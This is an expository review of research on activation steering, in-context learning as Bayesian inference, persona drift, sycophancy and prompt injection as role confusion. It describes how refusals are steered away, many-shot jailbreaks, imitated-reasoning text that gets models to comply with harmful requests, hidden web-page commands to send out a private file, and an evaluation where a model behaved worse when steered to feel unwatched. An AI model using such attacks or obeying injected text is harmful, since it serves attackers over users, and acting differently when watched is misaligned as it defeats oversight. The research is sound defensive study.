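They tested it on two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing in a positive tone, being polite, giving the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and giving it as plain text. They also measured how steering affected accuracy on general knowledge questions or on the mathematics problems themselves. On a small tuning set, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80 percent of the unsteered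 model's accuracy.

Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave and lost less accuracy, though full steering sometimes gave stronger control. Prompting worked well for positive tone, politeness and boxed answers, but steering worked better for refusals and plain answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to put mathematical answers in boxes, so a prompt asking for plain text has to overcome that tendency. The prompts were only one or two sentences long, and more insistent ones might have worked better.

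They also compared prefix steering on OLMo 3 7B with methods that weaken the vector gradually or adjust its strength at every token. Some of these gave more control, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy over stopping early.

A stronger vector at one token can partly make up for steering fewer tokens. For a single attention head, the strength must be multiplied by the total attention on all the originally steered tokens, divided by the attention on the one still steered. If two steered tokens receive one quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the first requires four times the strength. This is an approximation, because steering also changes the attention weights.

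Nobody yet knows how the effect lasts after steering stops. In one example, a model steered only at the last prompt token began its answer with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. Having written "Sorry" may have led it to continue refusing. That explanation is less convincing when steering affects the format of a final answer, which comes after a long stretch of reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the steered token's altered keys and values stay in the cache, where later tokens can attend to them just as they would attend to an instruction. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments cannot separate these explanations. One test would be to keep the words generated so far, recompute the cache without steering and see whether the behaviour continues.

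If the cache carries the effect, the success of prefix steering fits well with the uneven effects that Heyman and Vandeputte observed. Each later token would draw more or less on the altered token depending on its query, as it does with an instruction, whereas full steering pushes all later tokens equally.

### Prompts reach only some activations

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, with probability one, no prompt produces a given steered activation in the unsteered model. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space; here, the function maps prompts to activations.

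The proof builds on a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) that language models are almost surely injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce the same activation. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random weights with which training starts. For example, if a model has a single weight $\theta$ and two prompts produce the activations $\theta$ and $\theta^2$, these are equal only if $\theta$ is 0 or 1. A weight drawn from a bell curve has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 1.

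Real models have many more weights, but the argument is the same. If the MLPs use smooth functions, each activation is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. The squared distance between two prompts' activations is then real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero for all weights or, with probability one, nonzero at randomly chosen weights. A single example of weights that give the two prompts different activations rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that a finite number of gradient-descent steps preserves the result, so it covers trained models.

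Only countably many prompts exist, and only finitely many fit into a model's context, so prompts can produce only countably many points in a continuous space of activations. Adding a random vector to one of these points will almost surely give a point that no prompt produces, just as adding a random real number to 3 will almost surely not give an integer.

Steering vectors used in practice are not random, so Mishra and colleagues proved two further cases. The first is a difference-in-means vector, which is computed from the model's own activations and is therefore also a real-analytic function of the weights. The same argument applies once they find example weights for which the steered activation differs from the prompt's. The second is a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation exactly. It can match at one token, but the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

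Mishra and colleagues find the example weights for difference-in-means vectors by assuming that there is no position at which all the prompts used to compute the vector have the same token. They say this is true of all practical sets of prompts, but taken literally it is false for most chat models, whose prompts begin with the same special marker. This error is probably harmless, because the proof needs only one example of suitable weights and other weights may well work.

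### Searching for a matching prompt

Nobody can run every possible prompt, so Mishra and colleagues tried two more limited searches. They used three open models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and steered them either by removing the direction linked to refusal or by adding a vector for an evil persona.

The first search used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, then moves to the next position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering a ten-token prompt takes at most a million trials, whereas testing every combination would take $10^{50}$. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations. With steered activations, it found no match even for the first token, for any model or prompt. When the researchers accepted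 the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as usual.

The failure at the first token is less informative than it looks. The first token can attend only to itself, so a prompt can change its activation only by changing the token, but steering adds its vector there anyway. A prompt could imitate steering only at later tokens, probably with extra text in front of them, but SipIt assumes that the two prompts have the same length.

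The second search allowed extra text. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before a new harmful request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. In the other two models, this distance rose only slightly.

Total distance is a poor measure of whether the examples did the same thing as steering, because a long context also changes many things unrelated to refusal. Suppose steering moves an activation from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$ and the examples move it to $(2, 5)$. The examples have reproduced the full steering shift, but the distance to the steered activation has grown from 2 to 5. Measuring the shift along the steering direction would have shown whether the examples reproduced any of the vector's effect.

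Some smaller attempts to reproduce steering with a prompt also failed. An automatic prompt optimiser produced neither the steered answer nor the steered activations. When the researchers told the Llama model to copy out a steered answer, it did so word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones.

### What an exact mismatch leaves open

The theorem concerns only exact equality. Even a steering vector one millionth of its usual length would take the model to a state that no prompt reaches, although no one would notice any change in the answer. A difference in activations therefore does not by itself imply a difference in behaviour. The same is true of paraphrases, which also never share an activation.

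Mishra and colleagues partly accept this. They leave how close a prompt can come to a steered activation for future work, and they note that jailbreaks may succeed without resembling steering internally. But they also write that no real prompt exhibits steered behaviour, a claim their theorem does not show. The copied answer is a small counterexample to it, at least in the visible text.

The number of possible prompts does not determine how closely their activations can match steered ones. If each of 2,000 dimensions is divided into ten intervals, the activation space has $10^{2000}$ cells. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are also $10^{2000}$ prompts of 400 tokens. Longer prompts outnumber the cells, but their activations could all lie in a small part of the space, far from the steered activations.

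The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round activations to a limited number of digits, so two different calculations can in principle produce the same vector. Mishra and colleagues concede that the proof does not cover this. They repeated their searches on a version of Llama with 4-bit weights and again found no match.

These results are consistent with steering's success at imitating prompts. Adding a suitable vector can always produce the activation that a prompt would, whereas choosing words can produce only a limited set of activations. The result about designed vectors also agrees with the findings of Heyman and Vandeputte and of Zhu and Zhu, since a vector that matches a prompt's effect at one token will usually need to change for the next. A Bayesian account that treats prompting and steering as two ways of changing a model's beliefs is also compatible with these results,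 provided that it claims only similar behaviour and not identical activations.

### Steering results as evidence about prompts

Safety researchers often steer a model out of refusing and conclude that its safety training is fragile. Such a result is direct evidence of a risk for models whose weights are public, but users of a closed model cannot steer it. Mishra and colleagues argue that evaluations should report vulnerability to steering separately from vulnerability to prompts.

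That advice follows from the difference in access and does not depend on their theorem. An experiment in the same paper supports it more directly. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple attack that controls how the model's answer begins, using 572 harmful requests. In six ordinary chat models, each attack worked on at least 77 percent of the requests. A seventh model, a version of Llama 3 8B, had extra training against disturbances to its activations. Steering still worked on 91 percent of the requests to that model, while the simple attack never worked.

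The success rates are rough. The software counted an answer as harmful if it lacked common refusal phrases, and by that standard some of the smaller models complied with about half of the requests without any attack. The seventh model resisted one text-based attack, but another might have succeeded. Still, the large gap between 0 and 91 percent shows that a steering result can greatly overstate what a given text-based attack will achieve.

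For the other six models, steering would have been a fair guide. A successful steering attack shows that the model can still produce the harmful content and that its refusal depends on activations that someone can shift. Both are good reasons to look for a prompt with the same effect, but users are shown to be able to exploit the weakness only when such a prompt is found.

The same caution applies when developers use steering to test for hidden behaviour. Mishra and colleagues describe an evaluation by Anthropic in which a Claude model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. When the testers used steering to suppress the model's awareness that it was being evaluated, unsafe behaviour increased, reaching 8 percent in one trial with a particular vector. The model may behave worse when it treats a situation as real. The vector may also have disturbed the model in a way that no real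 conversation would, since even random vectors can weaken refusal. Testing random vectors of the same length, or realistic prompts that the model does not recognise as a test, would help distinguish these explanations.

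## What happens as evidence builds up over a long context?

As examples of a behaviour accumulate in a prompt, the probability that the model shows it tends to stay low at first, then rise steeply and level off. An equation with four fitted parameters reproduces this curve, and how steering shifts it, in four open models. The equation comes from a Bayesian account in which examples are evidence about the kind of text the model is continuing. The account fits conversations less well, because a conversation's effect on the model also depends on the topic, the latest message and the source of a claim.

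### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes that models learn from examples in a prompt because their training rewards them for working out what kind of document they are reading. Biographies often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that recognises a biography can predict its next word better. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden property a latent concept. Few real documents list "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", but a model that infers what the examples have in common will continue with "Polish".

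In this account, every concept makes its own prediction, and the model averages them:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The last factor is the concept's weight. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that concept.

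Suppose there are only two concepts, and the odds of the first against the second start at 1 to 100. Each example is three times as probable under the first concept as under the second, so the odds are 81 to 100 after four examples and 243 to 100 after five. The natural log of the odds starts at $-4.6$ and rises by 1.1 with each example. When it is zero, the first concept has a probability of 50 percent.

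Xie and colleagues proved a result of this kind for documents produced by hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving at random between hidden states, with probabilities set by the concept. The main difficulty is that a prompt made of separate examples contains jumps, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", that are rare in training documents. The prediction still becomes optimal as examples accumulate if each example distinguishes the right concept from the others by more than the error these jumps introduce. If some concepts are too similar for that, longer examples still reduce the prediction error.

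They also trained small transformers and recurrent networks on artificial documents of this type. Both learned from examples in their prompts, and did better with more examples and longer ones. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, so it shows how predicting text can produce in-context learning, but not that large language models work this way. The trained models were also sensitive to the order of the examples, which the theory does not explain. Shen and colleagues cited order effects against the gradient-descent account, but these effects are as much a problem for a Bayesian model that only counts examples.

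### Examples and steering in one equation

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a formula for real models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They consider only two concepts, a target behaviour $c$ and everything else, and write the log odds of $c$ as the sum of three terms.

The first part is the prior, a constant $b$, and the second is the evidence from $N$ examples that all show the target behaviour. Earlier studies had found that later examples count for less, following a power law. If the $n$th example contributes an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, the total evidence grows roughly as $N^{1-\alpha}$, whereas it would grow in proportion to $N$ if every example counted equally.

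The third part is steering. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that its log odds rise linearly along that direction. Adding a steering vector with strength $m$ then changes the log odds by a fixed amount for each unit of strength, whatever the prompt contains. The full equation is

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

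where $x$ is the context, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the evidence. The target behaviour becomes more likely than not when the right-hand side passes zero. If $am + b$ is negative, this happens at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change to the model's prior because its effect does not depend on the examples. The equation cannot confirm that description, because an instruction worth a fixed amount of evidence would also add a constant and give the same formula.

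As an example with invented numbers, let $b = -4$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the log odds are then $-4 + 0.5\sqrt{N}$. The table gives the probability of the target behaviour.

| Examples | No steering | Steering adds 2 | Steering subtracts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 2% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 144 | 88% | 98% | 50% |

Steering towards the behaviour moves the midpoint from 64 examples to 16, and steering away moves it to 144. The same shift of 2 raises the probability by 38 points after 16 examples but by only 10 points with no examples or with 144. A small change to the prompt or the steering strength can therefore have a large effect near the midpoint and almost none far from it.

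### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five sets of 1,000 questions, each about one persona. Three personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two expressed forms of moral nihilism. Each question asked the model whether it would make a given statement. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half the questions and "No" to the other half, so the model could not match the persona by always giving the same answer. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers. The steering vectors were differences in means.

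In Llama-3.1-8B, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data. The predicted and actual numbers of examples at the midpoint had a correlation of 0.97. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results, although the midpoint correlation was lower in Qwen, at 0.91. Llama-3.1-70B also followed the equation, but it started matching the persona after a few examples.

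The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers tested the equation on held-out steering strengths after fitting it to the same personas at other strengths. The result shows that the curves are smooth and have the expected shape, but not that the equation can predict a new persona's curve. The researchers had also picked personas that the models were likely to learn within 128 examples. The correlation was still 0.96 when they replaced the personas with a sentiment task whose labels had been swapped, and 0.87 for traits the models already showed, such as an interest in science.

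The equation fails when steering is strong. Beyond a certain strength, which differs between personas, the probability of the persona's answer moves back towards 50 percent, even after many examples. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, the steering vectors had no clear effect. The parameters also describe average behaviour over many questions. For a single question, the equation implies that a vector with positive $a$ always raises the probability of the target behaviour, but Tan and colleagues found many questions on which steering lowered it.

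### Many-shot jailbreaking

The steep part of the curve helps explain an attack that Anil, Durmus and colleagues described in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), when developers began to offer much longer contexts. The attacker fills the prompt with demonstrations, sometimes hundreds, of an assistant behaving in ways the model was trained to avoid. A few demonstrations have little effect, but with enough of them the model continues the pattern.

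Anil and colleagues found that the attack's effectiveness followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, and that it worked on the most widely used commercial models of the time. *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that Claude 2.0's performance on harmless tasks learned from examples followed very similar curves. The attack therefore seems to use the same ability that lets a model learn a new format or classification task from its prompt.

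The equation suggests why safety training might make the attack need more demonstrations without preventing it. Training can lower $b$, which makes the unwanted behaviour less likely at the start, or lower $\gamma$, which gives each demonstration less effect. In the invented example, lowering $b$ from $-4$ to $-8$ moves the midpoint from 64 demonstrations to 256, and so does halving $\gamma$. As long as $\gamma$ stays above zero, a long enough prompt still reaches the midpoint. Reducing $\gamma$ for all behaviours would also make the model worse at learning from useful examples.

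The power law and the equation make different predictions for very long prompts. Under Anil and colleagues' power law, quadrupling the number of demonstrations always divides the negative log probability of the unwanted answer by the same factor. In the invented case, going from 16 to 64 demonstrations divides it by about 3, from 2.13 to 0.69. Under the power law, going from 64 to 256 would divide it by about 3 again and give the unwanted answer a probability of about 80 percent, while the equation gives 98 percent. Tests with at most 128 examples provide little evidence about which is right for prompts several times longer.

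Somewhat later models still show the effect. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and notes that the original research found that the attack worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. Bigelow and colleagues' persona experiments show similar learning curves in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show whether the leading models of 2026, which have newer safety training and separate filters, are still vulnerable.

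### Directions that reverse during a conversation

The equation relies on the direction for a concept keeping its meaning however long the context becomes. The "opposite day" experiment described earlier, in which a short exchange reversed the output of a probe for factual answers, cast doubt on this. Lampinen and colleagues then trained a more robust probe on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, so that it had to identify factual answers in either case.

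They tested the new probe on Gemma 3 27B after replaying two written conversations as though the model had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe still separated true from false answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. But for questions on the topic of the conversation, it tended to score false answers as more factual than true ones.

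The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | 0 |

An answer to the consciousness questions counts as accurate if it agrees with the researchers that the model has no conscious experiences, which some people would dispute. The chakra questions have less ambiguous answers.

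Further tests suggest that the reversal depends on the role the model is playing. When a script had two copies of a language model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth as the model took each side. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had a much weaker effect than the conversations, despite the similar subject. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the scores partway back. Lampinen and colleagues therefore interpret the changes as role-play rather than changes in what the model knows. A Bayesian can accept this reading by treating the role as the latent concept, but the swings are hard to explain if evidence only accumulates.

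The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and barely visible in the 4-billion one. This could mean larger models adapt more strongly to context, or the smallest model processed the long conversation poorly.

These results suggest that a probe built from short prompts may be unreliable for detecting false statements in long conversations. Testing the probe on general facts at the end of a conversation might not reveal the problem, because it still worked on those. The test would also need to include questions on the subject of the conversation. An unsupervised method for finding factual directions, which needs no labelled answers, was even less reliable and often did worse than chance on general facts after a conversation.

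Steering vectors can fail in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues built one from the activations just before an answer, to push the model towards "Yes". It worked with no earlier conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it pushed the model towards "No". To explain this reversal, $a$ in Bigelow and colleagues' equation would have had to change sign.

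The study covers only a few conversations and does not identify the mechanism behind the reversals. The probe also read activations after the model had been given an answer, so its scores cannot show what caused the model to choose one.

### Persona drift

Conversations can also move a model away from the character it was trained to play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and again as itself. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's normal answers minus the average for the roles. Steering the models away from the Assistant end made them more willing to claim a human name or life story, and they sometimes wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

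Lu and colleagues then had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though the simulated users were not trying to get the models to break their rules. Some of the positions farthest from the Assistant end came after messages that disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature.

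Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position during this drift depends mostly on the latest user message. A numerical summary of that message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. This does not look like the steady accumulation of evidence, in which the latest message should predict how far the model moves and its position should depend on everything said so far.

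That conclusion may be too strong, because the messages in a conversation resemble one another. If a message is about grief, the earlier ones probably were too, so the summary contains some information about the history. Sending the same message after several different conversations would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the history.

Drift makes harmful answers more likely, but only moderately. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the models a role, asked an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Models near the Assistant end very rarely complied.

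To limit drift, Lu and colleagues use activation capping, which moves an activation only if its component along the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1. If $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 3$, an activation of $(1, 4)$ moves to $(3, 4)$, while $(5, 4)$ does not change. Ordinary steering would move both. Lu and colleagues set the threshold near the typical value for the model's normal answers and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

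Capping reduced harmful answers to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on four tests of general ability. The jailbreaks had originally succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work after a 60 percent reduction. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold based on results from the same jailbreak and ability tests, so new attacks might succeed more often. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

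### More than two concepts

Two concepts can be enough when every example in the prompt shows the same behaviour and each answer either matches it or does not. They are too few for most conversations, where a model that stops acting as the Assistant could take on many different characters. Lu and colleagues give the example of an angel and a demon, which are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

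The Bayesian account can include any number of concepts. If $s_k$ is the log prior of concept $k$ plus the evidence for it, then

$$p(c_k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}.$$

Suppose the Assistant has a score of 4 and the angel and the demon each have a score of 0, which gives the Assistant a probability of 96 percent. If the conversation lowers the Assistant's score to 0, each character has a probability of one third. If the conversation also raises the demon's score to 2, the demon's probability becomes 79 percent. Measuring only the distance from the Assistant would not show whether the conversation favoured the demon or the angel.

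Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited to two concepts. Even with more concepts, the formula would have no term for changes in a direction's effect during a conversation, which the reversed steering vector suggests can happen. It would also have no term for the source of a piece of evidence, which matters when a user tells the language model something false.

### Yielding to a user's suggestion

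Models often drop a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one, a behavior researchers call factual sycophancy. The usual explanation is that training on human ratings teaches models to seek approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models that yield to the user are mostly updating on new information as they ordinarily do, but giving too much weight to an unsupported claim.

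Bayes' rule shows how much weight a claim deserves. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 95 percent sure of the first, which corresponds to log odds of about 3. If a source that is right 90 percent of the time backs the second, the log odds should fall by $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2, leaving the model 68 percent sure of its original answer. A source that does no better than chance should not change the model's confidence.

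Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly when asked neutrally, added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer, and varied the source of that sentence. Claims from an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool changed the models' answers far more often than the user's opinion did. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate in the past. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

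An unsupported claim had more influence on the models when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or stranger the user had mentioned. To test whether the models were trying to please the user, Shapira and colleagues told them either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's suggestion had about the same effect in both cases, and separate checks showed that the models had registered who would see the answer. This is evidence against the idea that the models adjust their answers to please whoever will see them. But training for approval could still have created a habit of agreement that persists when the user won't see the answer.

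Models that yielded less to users also tended to accept fewer claims from reliable sources. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of the user's suggestions and 27 percent of those from sources described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 percent. A low sycophancy score can therefore partly reflect resistance to suggestions from any source. System prompts that discouraged sycophancy lowered both rates, even though they mentioned only the user. But the models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not acknowledge a claim and say they disagreed with it. Their answers in a normal conversation might be more discriminating.

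Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much setting it to zero would increase the loss $\ell$ on sycophantic answers, using the first-order approximation $-w\,\partial \ell / \partial w$. They excluded the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, out of billions. Both models became less sycophantic, including on new questions and under new kinds of user pressure. They also accepted information from reliable sources less often, even when it would have corrected a mistake.

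Performance on general tests hardly changed, and the models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. So accepting a claim and learning a pattern from examples depend at least partly on different weights, although both count as updating on evidence in the Bayesian account. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before, compared with 70 to 85 percent when they repeated the original selection with different samples. This suggests that the two behaviours depend on partly the same weights.

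Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging updates and do not claim that models follow it. Judging a particular answer this way requires knowing how confident the model was and how reliable the source is, and in most conversations we know neither. Their conclusion covers only factual claims. They found no consistent evidence that excessive praise for a user's work, or excessive support for their moral views, depends on the same weights.

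## Why does a model obey text it should treat as data?

A model obeys text it should treat as data at least partly because its internal encoding of who wrote a passage depends more on how the passage sounds than on the markers of its source. In one open model, commands hidden in web pages succeeded far more often when the model's activations resembled those for a user's own words. Injected text also competes with the user's instruction for attention. These findings don't fully explain the obedience, because a model can recognise an injection and still act on it.

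### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a web page about tomatoes, and the page contains the sentence "Answer in verse." If the model writes the summary in verse, the prompt injection has worked. Verse is harmless, and the model would be right to use it if the user had asked, but here the page's author has decided how the model answers.

A jailbreak doesn't require the model to mistake who is speaking, because a user can attempt one openly. Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap when someone disguises a forbidden request as text with more authority, for example by making a user message look like part of the system prompt. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied both this overlap and injections against agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools.

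### Role tags and the order of authority

Chat software puts special tokens called role tags around each stretch of context to mark its source. The tags are meant to indicate to the model how much authority the text has.

| Role | Source of the text | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|
| System | The operator | Takes priority over the user |
| User | The person making the request | The model follows it within the operator's limits |
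| Tool | Web pages, files and other outside data | The model uses it as information but does not obey it |
| Reasoning | The model's own working | The model trusts it and acts on its conclusions |
| Assistant | The model's own answers | The model continues from them |

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. But the model receives all the text as one sequence, and it has to learn what the tags marking each source mean.

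Ordinary conversations make this hard to learn because the style of the text matches its tags. Text under user tags sounds like a person asking for something, and text under reasoning tags sounds like a model thinking. A model could therefore do well in training by relying on the style and largely ignoring the tags.

Earlier studies moved instructions from one role to another and found that the model's output often stayed the same. Ye and colleagues point out that the model may misidentify the role, or it may identify the role correctly but not follow the order of authority among roles. Both explanations fit the same output, so the researchers examined the model's activations to distinguish them.

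### Probes that learn only from tags

A probe fitted to ordinary conversations could also rely on style. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text for each model and made a copy of every passage under the tags of each role. They also matched the positions of the copies in the context. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe that turns a token's activation $h$ into a probability for every role $r$:

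$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_s \exp(w_s \cdot h + b_s)}.$$

Here $w_r$ and $b_r$ are the weights and the constant that the probe learns for role $r$. The researchers left out the tag tokens, so the probe had to detect how a tag changes the activations of the text inside it. A token's reasoning score is the probability the probe gives to the reasoning role, and its user and tool scores are defined the same way.

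They first tried the probes on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, using a conversation about growing tomatoes. The table gives the average reasoning score, measured in the middle layer, for the text the model had originally written as reasoning.

| Tags around the conversation | Reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

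With correct tags, the reasoning score was only 3 percent for the user's messages and 5 percent for the model's answers, so the probe worked on real dialogue. The probe had learned only from tags, yet it kept its signal when they were removed. Even inside user tags, the reasoning text had a user score of just 2 percent. The style of the text evidently moves the activations in much the same direction as a reasoning tag does.

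Because a single conversation is weak evidence, they repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open models. This time they put tool tags around text that users had written, which roughly matches what happens when an agent reads a page with a hidden command. If tags determined the encoding, text in tool tags would have a user score close to zero and a tool score close to 100 percent.

| Model | User score with user tags | User score with tool tags | Tool score with tool tags |
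|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags still have some effect, though it is often hard to see in percentages near 100. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe's odds for the user role fell from about 330:1 to about 7:1. In the other models, they fell by about half at most. Style outweighed the tags in all four models from the early layers onwards.

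Position can also outweigh tags. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context had a system score close to 100 percent, and the score fell steadily for later tokens. When Ye and colleagues inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into the context, its system score was about 5 percent. This may help explain why models sometimes follow users' instructions over operators' instructions. In 160 prompts where the two conflicted, the ratio of system to user scores predicted, with an AUROC of 0.74, which one the model would follow. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

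### Has the model lost track of the tags?

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representations, but the probes support a weaker claim.

Suppose a user tag adds $(1, 0)$ to a token's activation and a tool tag adds $(-1, 0)$. A probe trained on neutral text will then use only the first entry, classifying positive values as user and negative values as tool. Suppose also that user-style text adds $(3, 4)$. Under a tool tag, this text has activation $(2, 4)$, so the probe classifies it as user.

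But a later part of the model might compute four times the first entry minus three times the second. The effect of style then cancels out, so the result is $-4$ for any text under a tool tag and 4 for any text under a user tag.

The probes therefore show that style outweighs tags along the directions they learned, but other directions could still carry information about the tags. Training a new probe to distinguish the two kinds of tag on user-style text could test this. If the probe succeeded, the model would still have the information it needs to respect the order of authority, and the failure would lie in how later layers use that information.

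### Role scores and successful attacks

To connect these scores with behaviour, Ye and colleagues tested text that imitates a model's own reasoning and argues for complying with a request. They tried 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models from 2025. Without this text, the models complied with at most 4 percent. With it, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini complied with more than 80 percent, and the three GPT-5 models with 17 to 52 percent.

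The imitation worked through web pages too. Each of 100 pages contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The command alone succeeded at most 2 percent of the time, except in gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26 percent of the time. Adding imitated reasoning raised the success rate to between 56 and 70 percent. Ye and colleagues expect further safety training to teach models to detect this particular attack, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

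The quality of the argument hardly mattered. On the harmful requests, plainly absurd justifications worked 60 percent of the time and plausible ones 63 percent. The absurd ones should have done noticeably worse if the models had treated the text as someone else's argument. The result fits the idea that the models treated the text as their own earlier conclusions.

Style mattered much more. When another language model rewrote the imitations with the same argument but without the imitated style, their average success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. In gpt-oss-20b, the text's average reasoning score fell from 79 to 29 percent. The model's real reasoning averaged 68 percent, less than the original imitations. The imitations' scores started low and rose as the text went on, and Ye and colleagues suggest that a similar build-up might contribute to many-shot jailbreaking.

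To test ordinary injections against agents, they kept the hidden command fixed and wrote 212 versions of the text around it. Versions claiming that the command came from the user made up 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent by user score. They then ran the agent, again gpt-oss-20b, through 1,000 trials, each with a randomly chosen version and one of ten web pages. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of trials in the group with the lowest user scores and 70 percent in the group with the highest.

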